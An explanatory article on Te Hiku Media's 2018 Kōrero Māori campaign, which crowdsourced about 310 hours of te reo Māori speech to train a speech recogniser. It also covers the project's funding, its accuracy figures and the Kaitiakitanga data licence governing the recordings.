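# Keoni Mahelona and the 2018 Kōrero Māori campaign to collect Māori speech data

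## Why did a Māori radio station need thousands of people to read sentences aloud?

Kōrero Māori ("speak Māori") is a project to collect recorded speech in te reo Māori, the Māori language, which has been an official language of New Zealand since 1987. Te Hiku Media, a radio station and technology organisation in the far northern town of Kaitāia, runs the project and wanted the recordings to build speech recognition software for te reo Māori, which would turn speech into text. In early 2018, the station asked the public to record themselves reading Māori sentences off a screen. Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) reports that the station collected about 310 hours of speech over ten days.

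The station's full name is Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika. It dates its founding to 10 December 1990 and belongs collectively to five iwi (Māori tribes) of the Far North: Ngāti Kurī, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. Those details come from the station's own history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), whose title means "living language transmitted intergenerationally". (One of its partners gives 1991 instead.)

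Three people led the campaign. Peter-Lucas Jones, who is Māori and from Kaitāia, had been chief executive since 2012, and Suzanne Duncan was chief operating officer. Keoni Mahelona, now chief technology officer, is an engineer and physicist. He is a Native Hawaiian from Anahola, on Kauaʻi, and first came to New Zealand as a Fulbright Scholar, according to Te Pūnaha Matatini's *Keoni Mahelona*. A research fund helped pay for his placement at the station to build up its science and innovation, according to Waatea News' *Papa Reo digital vision wins science fund backing* (2019).

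### Many learners, few native speakers

The Native Schools Act of 1867 made English the only language of teaching for Māori children, and schools shamed and sometimes beat pupils who spoke te reo Māori. Many families later moved to cities, away from the communities where people still spoke it. According to the Pulitzer Center, the share of Māori who could speak the language fell from 90% to 12% within a generation. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Te Hiku Media staff, places the rapid decline between 1900 and 1950. From the 1970s, Māori campaigners set up immersion schools for children and classes for adults. Te reo Māori became an official language in 1987, and the government began to fund iwi radio stations in 1990.

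The revival produced many learners, but it could not add to the number of people who had grown up with the language before the decline. RNZ's *Siri, kei te pēhea te āhua o te rangi?* (2018) reported that about 150,000 people said in the last census before the campaign that they could talk about everyday things in Māori. Transcribing, word for word, a ninety-year-old speaking at full speed in a regional accent is much harder.

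Regional speech matters a good deal to Te Hiku Media, whose mission statement is about the Māori of its own district. Textbooks often teach one standard version of the language, while each iwi has its own accent, idioms and local history. Native speakers in the north, for example, commonly pronounce "wh" as "h", so the word spelled *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like *hakarongo*. Someone who learned te reo in a city classroom may never have heard this. Because 84% of the members of the five iwi live outside the Far North, most of them cannot pick it up from elderly relatives next door, and recordings are the next best way to learn it.

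### An archive without transcripts

Te Hiku Media had plenty of recordings. Since 1990 its staff had kept broadcast interviews with elders and recorded important community events, such as the opening of ancestral houses, first with tape recorders and later with video cameras. The archive includes the voice of Jones's grandmother, Raiha Moeroa, who was born in the late nineteenth century. In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Mahelona (2022) counted 50 VHS tapes, 600 digital video tapes and hundreds of cassettes. He separately listed 3,500 hours of "semi-labeled" audio gathered since November 2014, meaning that each item has a description and a note of its language, speakers and topics. These labels help listeners find a recording, but they don't include a transcript.

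In 2016 Jones began interviewing native speakers in their nineties. He wanted to show a transcript beside each interview, so that a learner could hover over a word or expression and see what it meant. The following year, after a project to digitise thousands of hours of old audio, the station developed Te Reo o Te Kāinga, a collection of transcribed video interviews with the local expressions tagged and explained. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* reports that the staff found the transcribing "laborious", and very few people had the skill to do it. If a skilled transcriber needs four hours for each hour of audio, which is an assumed rate, 3,000 hours of tape would take 12,000 hours, or about six years for one person working full time.

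With voice assistants such as Siri in mind, Mahelona started looking at whether a computer could write the first draft of a transcript. But a speech recogniser learns from labelled speech, which is audio paired with the exact text spoken. People usually produce labelled speech by transcribing audio, so Te Hiku Media needed transcripts to build the tool that would make them.

### Starting from the text

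Jones, Mahelona and Duncan solved this circular problem by having volunteers read written sentences aloud, instead of having transcribers write down recorded speech. Both methods produce an audio file and a matching sentence, and the order in which they were made doesn't matter for training the software.

Many beginning and intermediate speakers could read te reo aloud better than they could recognise the same words in a recording, so asking for readings let more people contribute. Māori has a phonetic alphabet, introduced in the nineteenth century when it was still an oral language, so a learner can sound out a sentence that she only half understands. The organisers chose sentences that together covered the full range of sounds in the language.

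Prompts have drawbacks. People reading from a screen don't talk the way elders do when they tell a friend a story, and learners mispronounce words. Somebody still has to check that the audio matches the sentence, although this is far quicker than typing out an unknown recording. The labelled speech therefore differs somewhat from the speech in the archive, and a recogniser trained on it has to cope with the difference. These drawbacks were easy to accept for a station with almost no labelled speech, since even a mediocre first draft of a transcript would save a transcriber some typing.

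### How a recogniser learns from the pairs

Te Hiku Media built its first recogniser with DeepSpeech, free software from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. DeepSpeech relies on a recurrent neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers that works through a sequence in order and carries some trace of what came earlier into each new step. Training goes roughly like this:

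1. The software cuts a recording into slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures how much energy each slice has at different pitches.
2. For every slice, the network outputs a probability for each letter of the alphabet, plus one for "no new letter here". At the start these are little better than guesses.
3. The software compares the output with the sentence that the volunteer read. Nobody has marked where in the audio each letter falls, so the software considers every way of stretching the sentence over the slices and adds up their probabilities. The total is P(text | audio), the probability that the network gives to the correct text.
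4. The software nudges the adjustable numbers in the direction that makes this probability higher. In practice it minimises −log P(text | audio), which is near zero when the network is confident and right, and large when the correct text looks unlikely to it.
5. The software repeats this for every pair, many times over.

Step 3 is the reason a plain sentence is enough of a label. Volunteers don't need to know any phonetics or mark any timings.

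The procedure also requires many speakers. A network trained on one person's voice can tie the letter "k" to the way that person says it and will then do badly on everyone else. "We need a large variation of people from different ages and different genders", Mahelona told the reporter Collins (2018), in *Te Hiku Media project teaching machines to speak te reo Maori*.

A second component, called a language model, learns from text alone. It estimates which words tend to follow which, and this helps the system choose between spellings that fit the sound about equally well. The model needs a lot of Māori text. Two student interns spent the summer of 2017–18 helping to collect it, as they describe in Te Pūnaha Matatini's *Te Reo Māori in New Zealand Parliament* (2018).

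### Measuring the errors

The usual score for a recogniser is its word error rate. Somebody prepares a correct transcript of recordings that played no part in the training, and the software lines up the recogniser's output against it. EPFL, the Swiss technical university, gives the standard terms, from which the rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words that the recogniser replaced with a wrong word (substitutions), D the number it left out (deletions), I the number it added (insertions), and N the number of words actually spoken.

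Suppose someone reads aloud the ten-word sentence "My grandmother told us where the eels used to run," and the recogniser writes "My grandmother told us where the seals used run." It has made one substitution ("seals" for "eels"), one deletion ("to") and no insertions, so the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 0) / 10, or 20%. The rate can exceed 100%, because a bad recogniser may insert any number of words that nobody said.

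Word error rate counts both mistakes equally, although the missing "to" is a nuisance and "seals" changes what the grandmother was talking about. Leoni and colleagues report that a new version of their model can improve on this measure yet look worse to a Māori language specialist, or the reverse. Their language specialists therefore read the output as well as the score before the station releases anything.

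### Who paid, and when

The main funder was Ka Hao, a government fund for Māori digital technology led by Te Puni Kōkiri (the Ministry of Māori Development) and the business ministry. The fund came out of a dispute over radio spectrum. The government refused to set aside for Māori any of the frequencies it was releasing for 4G mobile networks and offered NZ$30 million as a consolation, according to Waatea News' *$30m challenge to draw Maori to tech* (2017). Mahelona also linked the funding to this dispute in his 2022 slides, writing "4G treaty claim funded our speech recognition research".

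Accounts differ on the date of the grant. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* gives 2018, and a press release from the station, published by Scoop, gives "2017/2018". The ministry's records suggest 2017. For the year to June 2018, Te Puni Kōkiri's *Vote Māori Development* lists NZ$250,632 approved for Te Hiku Media's "Te Reo speech recognition", of which NZ$188,132 was paid that year. The list has 20 recipients, the same as the number of applications Ka Hao approved in 2016/17, and the fund had not yet confirmed any grants from its next round. Research Professional News (2017) covered the announcement of those 20 grants that July. By November, some recipients were already telling a forum in Auckland about their work on teaching computers Māori.

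So the first grant came months before the campaign. The 2018 date may well reflect a second grant, since Te Puni Kōkiri's *Ministers’ Report in relation to non-departmental appropriations* for the following year shows another NZ$250,000 from Ka Hao to the station.

Two other organisations helped. Te Pūnaha Matatini, a New Zealand research centre, had co-funded student internships at the station in the summer of 2016–17. One intern, Jamie Chow, built tools that showed staff who was watching and listening online. The project didn't involve speech recognition, but it led to conversations about what software te reo lacked, and Kōrero Māori grew out of those conversations, according to Te Pūnaha Matatini. Even then, Mahelona was asking who would own a language's data and the machines built with it. Dragonfly Data Science, a Wellington company, provided the machine learning expertise, as its *Partnership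 for Papa Reo* (2019) describes.

### From elders to everyone

Before appealing to the public, the station's staff explained the project to elders and asked them to come in and read phrases aloud. "That's the sort of content we want to transcribe", Mahelona says of their voices in the NVIDIA blog post *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. But a studio in Kaitāia can record only a limited number of people. Besides transcription, Mahelona and Jones wanted children to be able to talk to phones and other devices in Māori, which requires a speech recogniser that works for children, middle-aged people and learners as well as elders.

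Mahelona told Collins in February 2018 that the team thought it needed about 200 hours of speech for a good acoustic model, the part of a recogniser that links sounds to text. The average Kōrero Māori recording lasted 6.6 seconds, so 200 hours would take about 109,000 recordings. A volunteer who read fifty sentences would supply five and a half minutes, and the station would need about 2,200 such volunteers.

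## How was the campaign organised, and what did ten days yield?

Te Hiku Media had people reading aloud months before it appealed to the public. In November 2017, Jones told a Māori digital forum in Auckland that speakers were reading short blocks of text to teach software how sound and text connect, Waatea News reported in *Computers being taught te reo* (2017). Elders also came to the station to read phrases, but Mahelona later told NVIDIA that "eventually these efforts didn't scale". A website let volunteers anywhere record themselves at home.

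### A slow start

The team launched the campaign on Facebook in February 2018, most likely on the 17th. Collins's article, published on Saturday 24 February, reported that the launch had been "on Saturday". Since then, 400 new users had joined and the site had gained one hour of recordings. That is an average of nine seconds per new user, enough for one or two sentences, so many of them must have read almost nothing after signing up. At an hour a week, reaching the target of 200 hours would take nearly four years.

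The pace then picked up. On 8 March RNZ reported a total of more than 33 hours from more than 400 people. If that headcount was up to date, the campaign had gained few new volunteers since February, and the existing ones had read far more, about five minutes each on average. Even at this faster pace, the team would have needed another two months to reach 200 hours.

### Recording and checking

The Kōrero Māori website showed visitors one sentence in te reo Māori at a time. They recorded themselves reading it, played the recording back and clicked "save" if it sounded good, and then the next sentence appeared. Visitors could also listen to recordings and give each a thumbs up or thumbs down for pronunciation. Mahelona described this to Collins as crowdsourcing the quality control, and said that experts in te reo were listening too. The experts mattered because many volunteers were learners,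 who may well approve a recording that mispronounces a vowel the same way they do.

Te Hiku Media wrote its own recording software. Mozilla was starting Common Voice, a project that collects donated speech for public datasets, at about the same time. In *Mozilla Voice STT in the Wild!*, a thread on Mozilla's forum, the station's staff said they didn't use it because their developer already knew Django, a free toolkit for building websites. They later found better reasons to have their own software. It let them label each recording in ways that suited te reo, such as whether it came from a native speaker and whether the pronunciation and intonation were correct. They could also keep the recordings within the community instead of putting them in the public domain.

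The recordings could be labelled later, though. In his 2022 slides, Mahelona advised other Indigenous groups that "You can always label, you can't always collect". A specialist can note a speaker's accent years after the recording, but a speaker in her nineties may not live long enough to be recorded later.

Checking fell far behind collection. By 2022 the project held 505 hours of speech, and reviewers had checked 148 hours, or 29%, according to Mahelona. He put the share of "poor" recordings, such as those with incorrect pronunciation, at 17%. If that is a share of the reviewed audio, it comes to about 25 hours. The rest may be better or worse, depending on how the reviewers chose what to listen to.

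The harm a poor recording does depends on its use. A recogniser meant for learners may benefit from training on some of their mistakes, as long as they read the right words. The same recording would be a bad example for software that corrects pronunciation, unless someone had labelled it. The staff later used their recogniser to help with the backlog, a process they called "machine review". Presumably the software transcribes each recording and flags it if the transcript differs too much from the sentence on the screen.

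It is less clear where the organisers found sentences that covered all the sounds of te reo Māori, which has ten consonants and five vowels, each of which can be short or long. Vowel length can change a word's meaning: *keke* is a cake and *kēkē* is an armpit. If the sentences had few long vowels, the software would have little chance to learn the difference.

The sentences on the website may have come from the text that the two interns were gathering for the language model. Judging by the title of their account for Te Pūnaha Matatini, that text included Māori from Parliament. But no published account connects it with the sentences on the website.

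### A competition between groups

The team then switched to recruiting groups. Jones, Mahelona and Duncan contacted all the Māori community groups they could find, including kapa haka troupes, which perform traditional song and dance, and clubs that race waka ama, or outrigger canoes. The group that submitted the most recordings would win $5,000, according to the Pulitzer Center.

Recruiting through groups like these has practical advantages over a general appeal on Facebook. The groups meet regularly, their leaders can keep reminding people, and one phone call can reach dozens of members. Kapa haka performers also sing and chant in te reo at rehearsals, so reading a Māori sentence aloud is less daunting for them than for most people.

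Radio and newspapers also publicised the campaign. On 7 March Jones explained the project in an interview for 95bFM's *Māori Voice Recognition* (2018), and national radio broadcast a report by Hurihanganui (2018), *Te Hiku Media teaches Siri te reo Māori*. RNZ published its figure of 33 hours the next morning, so these two broadcasts probably contributed little to that total, though they may have helped the campaign afterwards.

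The station's most pressing problem was its archive of untranscribed interviews, but the coverage mostly presented the project as a way to get phones to speak Māori. That was also an aim. Mahelona told RNZ that young people were on Snapchat and Instagram, using devices that did not speak te reo.

### Which ten days?

The campaign took more than ten days to collect hundreds of hours of speech, though short accounts can give the impression that it lasted only ten. On 8 March, nineteen days after the probable Facebook launch, the total was still about 33 hours, so any ten-day period that produced 300 hours must have ended after that date. Mathias (2022), in *Inside the fight for Māori data sovereignty*, writes that Te Hiku Media launched a competition in 2018 and had hundreds of hours within ten days, which can be true of the competition but not of the whole campaign.

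The latest possible date is harder to establish. The station's staff wrote on Mozilla's forum that they had used DeepSpeech since May 2018. Mahelona says in *Rebooting AI for Māori Language Learning*, a Radical Imagination podcast interview, that they had a working recogniser three months after collecting the recordings. If they already had the recordings when they started using DeepSpeech, the competition probably took place in March or April. None of the published accounts gives its first or last day.

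The 310-hour total may include about 33 hours that volunteers had recorded by 8 March. If so, the competition may have brought in closer to 277 hours, or 28 a day instead of 31. Either figure is far above anything the campaign had managed before.

### The yield

The Pulitzer Center gives the result as 310 hours of speech, in some 200,000 recordings by roughly 2,500 people. The averages are easy to work out:

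- 310 hours is 1,116,000 seconds, so a recording lasted about 5.6 seconds.
- Each person made 80 recordings on average.
- Each person supplied about 7.4 minutes of speech.

The average of 5.6 seconds is a second shorter than the 6.6 seconds Mahelona reported in 2022 for the larger collection. People racing for a prize may have read faster, or the later sentences may have been longer. Rounding in the totals could also explain part of the difference.

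The averages per person are less certain. NVIDIA says more than 2,500 people "signed up" to read, but the first week had shown that signing up didn't always lead to recording. If half of them never recorded anything, the rest averaged about 15 minutes each.

Some people recorded far more phrases than average. Te Mihinga Komene, an educator who promotes digital technology as a way to revive te reo, recorded 4,000, which is fifty times the average and 2% of all the recordings. At 5.6 seconds each, her phrases come to more than six hours of audio, not counting retakes.

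Such dedication has a drawback, because training a recogniser requires many different voices. Fifty people like Komene could have produced all 200,000 recordings, so the number of hours is a poor guide to how varied the speech was. However, Leoni and colleagues report that the Kōrero Māori recordings contain a lot of regional variation from around New Zealand, which suggests that the campaign reached well beyond the Far North.

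All these figures come from Te Hiku Media, directly or through journalists, and nobody outside the station seems to have counted the recordings. Its staff have been consistent about the main figure, "more than 300 hours" in ten days. Duncan, Jones and colleagues' *Kaitiakitanga* (2019), a conference talk a year after the campaign, gives that figure, as does Mahelona and Jones's *Indigenous ASR* (2020). The speech recogniser that followed also shows that they had a substantial amount of usable speech, although it can't confirm the exact total or the number of days.

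### Why people took part

The $5,000 prize works out to only about $16 for each of the 310 hours of finished audio, or two and a half cents a sentence. Only one group could win it, so all the other readers were unpaid.

The prize may still have been a strong incentive to compete. According to the Pulitzer Center, the contest became heated, and the change in pace fits that account. Volunteers recorded fewer than two hours a day between the Facebook launch and 8 March, and about 31 hours a day during the ten days. The pace then dropped again. If the collection stood at 310 hours in spring 2018, it grew by only 195 hours over the next four years.

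Te Hiku Media puts more weight on trust. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* attributes the amount of data gathered partly to the trust the station had built with Māori communities as a broadcaster and guardian of their recordings. Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who joined the project after seeing it on social media, went further, telling the Pulitzer Center that "no one could've done it except for a Māori organization". His claim is plausible but untested, since no outside company ran the same competition with the same prize.

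Trust can't explain the timing, however. People had as much reason to trust the station in February, when its Facebook appeal brought in one hour of speech in a week, as they did during the competition. But in the competition, somebody asked them directly, as members of a group, and gave them a rival and a reason to record immediately. The direct requests and the prize came at the same time, so there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

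Komene's case shows how contributors' motives mixed. The campaign offered a cash prize, but when she explained why it mattered to her, she talked about the station's promise to look after the recordings while contributors kept ownership of them. She was also a committed advocate for the language, so she was hardly a typical volunteer.

Charmaine Soljak, a radio announcer in Northland, may be closer to one. She enrolled in a three-year te reo course in 2015, after her five-year-old grandchild told her she had used a Māori phrase incorrectly. She was recording sentences within days of the Facebook launch, and told Collins that people take "great delight" in anything they can use in te reo.

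Mahelona told Radical Imagination that many volunteers enjoyed reading phrases in their own time and getting feedback on their pronunciation. The team hadn't planned for this, and later built a pronunciation app partly because of it.

The most likely explanation is that thousands of people were already willing to help a Māori station with the language, and the competition got them to do it in the same ten days. A larger prize from an organisation they distrusted might have bought some recordings, but the campaign provides no evidence either way.

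### The first recogniser

In February 2018 the team still hadn't decided which software to use, Mahelona told Collins. It could collect recordings first and choose the software later, because a recording paired with its sentence can train almost any speech recogniser. Still, 310 hours was a small amount compared with the thousands of hours that developers typically used for English.

From May, the team trained Mozilla's DeepSpeech on the recordings, with help from the company Dragonfly Data Science. Mahelona thought the data had always been the hard part. In the podcast, he makes the training sound almost easy, saying they pulled some packages from the web and trained some models.

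The phonetic spelling of te reo helped. English spelling is hard to predict from sound, and "ough" is pronounced differently in "though", "through" and "tough". When the station's staff reported on Mozilla's forum that DeepSpeech worked "pretty well" for their language, they mentioned its phonetic spelling.

The first recogniser had a word error rate of 14%, or about one mistake for every seven words spoken, according to *Kōrero Māori*, a University of Cambridge abstract for a talk about the project. In the podcast, Mahelona puts the rate at "around" 15%. Press reports of "86% accuracy" describe the same result as the 14% error rate.

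The team measured the 14% error rate on campaign recordings held out of training. These were sentences read aloud, so the error rate on the archive's interviews was probably higher. The choice of test makes a large difference. Leoni and colleagues used a benchmark that the station put together later, and report that the error rate fell from 27% to 10% over successive versions.

The recogniser's 14% error rate was good enough for the job that had started the project, though it would be irritating in a voice assistant. The station used the recogniser to produce first drafts of transcripts from its archive of native speakers, which people then corrected. The staff later reported spending about US$1,000 a month on rented computers to keep the service available day and night.

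Kōrero Māori soon won Te Hiku Media the community category at the national Māori Language Awards, the Northern Advocate reported. The Māori Language Commission announced the awards at Te Papa, the national museum in Wellington.

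## What did contributors agree to, and who controls the recordings?

Te Hiku Media promised contributors that it would act as the guardian of their recordings. Komene, the educator who recorded 4,000 phrases, recalled the promise to the Pulitzer Center as "We look after it, but you still own your audio." That wording leaves much open, including who else may use the recordings and whether a speaker can take hers back.

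The station answered some of these questions in the Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) License, its written terms for holding and sharing data. The licence may not have existed when people made the recordings.

### The promise and the paperwork

The earliest datable mention of a written licence is in the University of Cambridge abstract, which links to a copy on the code-sharing site GitHub. The abstract has no date, but the university's website shows it beside talks from autumn 2018, about six months after the competition. In it, the station's staff describe the licence as "the formalisation of our cultural practices", which suggests the practices came first. Collins's newspaper article from the first week of the campaign didn't mention any terms, though such a short article would probably leave them out anyway. Volunteers may have accepted written terms on the 2018 website, but no published account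 includes them.

All recordings gathered through the project now fall under the Kaitiakitanga License, according to the Kōrero Māori app's App Store listing. If "all" includes the 2018 recordings and the licence came later, the station has applied terms that the original speakers never read. Few of them are likely to mind, since the terms mostly restrict outsiders.

The terms can also change. The station calls its licence a "living license", and under the 2021 wording in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, it will "evolve as we see fit". A volunteer who clicks "save" is therefore trusting Te Hiku Media to decide sensibly about uses that nobody has thought of yet, rather than approving a fixed list.

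*Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018), from the Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga, calls for "free, prior and informed consent" to any collection of Māori data. It allows for less well-defined consent, as in this case, if governance is stronger. By that standard, a lot depends on how the station governs the recordings.

### What the licence requires

Under the licence, Te Hiku Media is the guardian, not the owner, of the recordings and the tools it builds from them. Its role is in some ways like that of a trustee, who holds property for somebody else's benefit. A beneficiary can take a bad trustee to court, but no Kōrero Māori speaker is known to have tried to take Te Hiku Media to court.

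Any benefit from the data has to return to its source, meaning the community more than the individual contributor. The station reinvests the benefit in its language work, so someone who read eighty sentences gets a pronunciation app rather than a share of the income from a transcription contract.

Anyone who wants the recordings has to ask the station, which decides under tikanga, or Māori customs and protocols. It expects applicants to respect Māori values, stay within what contributors consented to, and pass any benefits back to Māori. Jones told the Pulitzer Center that the station's own data scientists also have to ask before trying something out, and that he had let some go because they "just want access to our data". Some requests have succeeded. A Cook Islands researcher built on the Māori data to train a first speech recogniser for a related language, with only tens of hours of recordings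 in that language.

Papa Reo, the station's programming interface, lets other organisations' software send in audio and get text back. It has the longest list of barred uses. Kukutai (2024) reports in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that it may not be used for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building collections of Māori language data. Users must also sign a legally binding agreement before they get access.

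### One licence, several versions

Te Hiku Media has written separate terms for its products, because a person who donates a recording is in a different position from a company that pays to have one transcribed. The terms for Rongo, its pronunciation app, are much more specific than the promise Komene remembered. Rongo analyses speech on the user's phone and sends the station no data unless the user chooses to share it. If a user shares a recording, the station becomes the guardian of that recording, the user's scores and their progress through the lessons. The station may then use all this to improve its models.

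Customers of the other two products keep guardianship of their own audio. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* covers its online transcription service, and its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the programming interface. Under both licenses, whoever submits the data decides whether Te Hiku Media may use it to improve its services.

| Version | Guardian of the data | Main terms |
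|---|---|---|
| Kōrero Māori recordings | Te Hiku Media | The station decides requests for access under tikanga |
| Rongo app | Te Hiku Media, for whatever a user shares | The station may train its models on shared recordings |
| Kaituhi transcription | Whoever uploaded the audio | No using it to build Māori datasets or language models |
| Papa Reo interface | Whoever submitted the data | Signed agreement; no surveillance, tracking or mining of Māori data |

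The ban on building datasets bars companies from using Kaituhi to train a rival recogniser. Without it, a company could run a thousand hours of Māori radio through Kaituhi and train its own recogniser on the audio and transcripts. It would gain much of the value of the volunteers' work without using their recordings. A drawback is that the ban also stops a small Māori organisation from doing the same thing without permission.

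### One speaker and a whole people

A speaker can agree to the use of her own recorded voice, but Māori also claim collective authority over the language she is speaking. New Zealand law gives that claim some support. Section 4 of the Māori Language Act, *Te Ture mō Te Reo Māori 2016*, declares te reo Māori a taonga (treasure) of iwi and Māori, and names them as its kaitiaki (guardians). The section doesn't mention recordings or appoint any particular organisation as guardian.

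In practice, Te Hiku Media controls the dataset as its guardian, though speakers still control their own voices. If a speaker wanted an American company to train on her voice and Te Hiku Media objected, she could read the company the same sentences again, and if she owns her audio, she ought to be able to give the company a copy. But the company would need many voices, and only Te Hiku Media can hand over the whole collection.

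The opposite conflict, in which a speaker wants her recording removed but the community wants to keep it, is harder to resolve. Te Mana Raraunga's principles call for a balance between individual and collective rights, and add that collective rights will prevail "in some contexts", without specifying which. A community seems to have little reason to insist on keeping seven minutes of prompted sentences. It has more reason to keep an interview with an elder who has since died, since that may be one of the few good records of a dialect, but her grandchildren may still prefer to keep it private.

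Te Hiku Media belongs to five iwi of the Far North, but people from around the country contributed recordings. The licences for Rongo, Kaituhi and Papa Reo don't give contributors a vote or an appeal, so a speaker from a South Island iwi who disagrees with one of Te Hiku's decisions can only try to persuade the organisation to change it.

The station has since taken part in a more formal process for some older recordings. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) describes an agreement that lets the station train its software on Māori material from the public broadcaster's archive. RNZ and the station signed it in December 2023. Ngā Taonga, the national audiovisual archive, which holds the recordings, then consulted Māori through a meeting and direct conversations with people and iwi. The three organisations settled on four conditions:

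- nobody makes money from access to the recordings;
- RNZ supplies only material that it has already broadcast and that carries no restrictions;
- the station doesn't rebroadcast or reuse the material beyond what they agreed;
- a review checks whether the tools have become better at dialects and at names no longer in use.

These conditions are narrower than the general licence, and it would be much easier to tell if somebody broke them. They are a good model for recordings whose speakers can no longer be asked.

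Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori researcher who specialises in digital sovereignty, doubts that anyone can claim this sort of authority over the language. He argues in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?* that no person or iwi owns te reo Māori, nor do Māori as a whole, and that people should use it everywhere. He praises the station's work but sees a conflict of interest, because the station criticised Lionbridge, an international translation company, for seeking Māori language data when the station was itself competing with Lionbridge to digitise the language.

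The conflict is real, because a guardian that builds products from what it guards has a commercial reason to keep rivals out. But Te Hiku Media is a charity that belongs to iwi, so its directors can't take the proceeds for themselves as a private company's shareholders could. Taiuru is also stricter than the station in one respect, since he regards automated Māori speech recognition as colonisation even when Māori build it.

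### Taking a recording back

Taiuru compares voice recording to a traditional story in which Māui traps his aunt's voice in a calabash, uses it to call her wind, and refuses to return it. Te Hiku Media could delete an audio file, but removing its influence from a speech recogniser already trained on it is much more difficult.

Every recording used in training adjusts the same numbers in the model, so there is no obvious part to remove if one speaker withdraws. The sure remedy is to train a new model without that speaker's recordings. An average volunteer supplied only 0.04% of the competition's recordings, so the new model would work about as well as the old one. The station trains new versions from time to time anyway, and could leave out withdrawn recordings in the next round with little extra work.

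It is unclear whether the station would let contributors withdraw their consent. The Rongo licence has no clause on withdrawal, and the 2018 promise, at least as Komene recalled it, didn't mention it. *Navigating the conflict between intellectual property, copyright, and mātauranga Māori* (2018), by the New Zealand law firm AJ Park, warns businesses that the guardians of Māori knowledge can withdraw their consent and that a new use requires fresh consent. The firm was writing about breweries' brand names, but it would be odd for the station, as a guardian, to offer its own contributors less.

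Apple's listing for the Kōrero Māori app classifies users' content as data "not linked" to their identity. This protects their privacy, but could also make it hard for the station to find a contributor's recordings if they ask for them back.

### The same sentences, on open terms

Like Kōrero Māori contributors, volunteers for Mozilla's Common Voice read sentences from a screen. Mozilla releases the recordings under CC0, a legal tool for giving up all rights in a work, so anyone may use them for any purpose, including commercial products and surveillance. Deleting an account removes the volunteer's username and email, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Mozilla Common Voice Dataset*, but no one can recall copies that have already been downloaded. Te Hiku Media doesn't release its recordings to the public, so it has a much better chance of honouring a contributor's decision to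 withdraw.

Openness has advantages for small languages, though. Kathleen Siminyu, a Kenyan researcher who worked on Common Voice, explained one in Mozilla's *Lend Me Your Voice* (2023). In her first job, at a telecoms company, she wanted to screen messages for incitement to violence during an election, but found no tool that worked in Kiswahili. With open data, someone in her position can start building one without asking for permission.

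But big technology companies can use the same data. Siminyu said investors had begun asking African startups why they should fund work on Kiswahili when OpenAI's Whisper already covered it. She wondered whether her network could share datasets with local startups but not with the large companies. By 2022 she had taken an interest in Te Hiku Media's licence, and she told the Pulitzer Center that year that she would like contributors to have "a say as to how the data set is used". Mozilla had begun exploring a similar licence in 2021.

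Mozilla later built the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where dataset owners choose the terms. In a 2025 notice announcing the platform to volunteers, Mozilla said that existing Common Voice datasets would stay under CC0 and that it planned to offer Common Voice communities other licences, including Nwulite Obodo (NOODL). The platform has since listed a set of translations from Mada, a language of Cameroon, under NOODL. According to the Mozilla Foundation, developers have needed an account on the platform and had to agree to its terms to download Common Voice data since October 2025.

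The platform launched officially that November. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025) presents it as an alternative to choosing between "open or closed", with custom licences and optional fees. In May 2026 it became a separate British company and began testing a feature that lets uploaders approve or refuse each request for their data. The Mozilla Foundation (2026) reported that more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets by then.

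This is close to Te Hiku Media's arrangement for access, and Siminyu's remarks suggest that the station's example had some influence. But Mozilla gives control to whoever uploads a dataset, and the uploader can still choose to make it available to everyone. Te Hiku Media's arrangement also includes a duty to the Māori people, which is much harder to build into a website.

### Is a closed collection justified?

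The licence's legal force remains uncertain. A signed Papa Reo agreement is an ordinary contract, so it binds the organisation that signed it but not a stranger who gets a recording some other way. Kukutai, a founder of Te Mana Raraunga who is sympathetic to the station, acknowledges that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. Te Kotahi Research Institute's *TKRI IP Guidelines* (2024) point out that the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights has no direct means of enforcement, so it doesn't fill the gap. For now the recordings' best protection is probably physical possession, because a company can't train on files it can't get.

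The Pulitzer Center reported in 2022 that only Te Hiku Media had used the licence, but there is at least one exception. The Service Innovation Lab, a New Zealand government team, says in an undated post, *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, that it got the station's permission to make the licence its default for material based on Māori knowledge. The team planned to embed the terms in its images, reports and videos so that they wouldn't get lost. No organisation other than Te Hiku Media is known to have used the licence to control a speech dataset.

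The number of groups that have adopted the licence may be the wrong way to judge it, because the station claims copyright in the text and forbids others to use it without approval. That is ironic for an organisation that prefers guardianship to ownership, but it is practical. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) points other groups to a guide for writing their own version, which makes sense if the terms are meant to reflect each people's customs.

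A closed collection is also hard for outsiders to check. They can test the station's tools, but they can't listen to the recordings to see how many are mispronounced or which regions are missing. By 2022, reviewers had checked only 29% of the collection, a figure that is public because Mahelona put it on a slide. The station could answer most of this objection without releasing anything by letting an independent researcher inspect a sample under the station's rules.

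Te Hiku Media has published some of its work, so the complaint that it uses open-source software without giving back is only partly true. The station describes the Kōrero Māori app as open source, and it has released *Nga Tautohetohe Reo*, a collection of Māori text from parliamentary debates, along with the code that extracted it. Those speeches were already public, whereas the volunteers had recorded themselves on the understanding that a guardian would look after the recordings.

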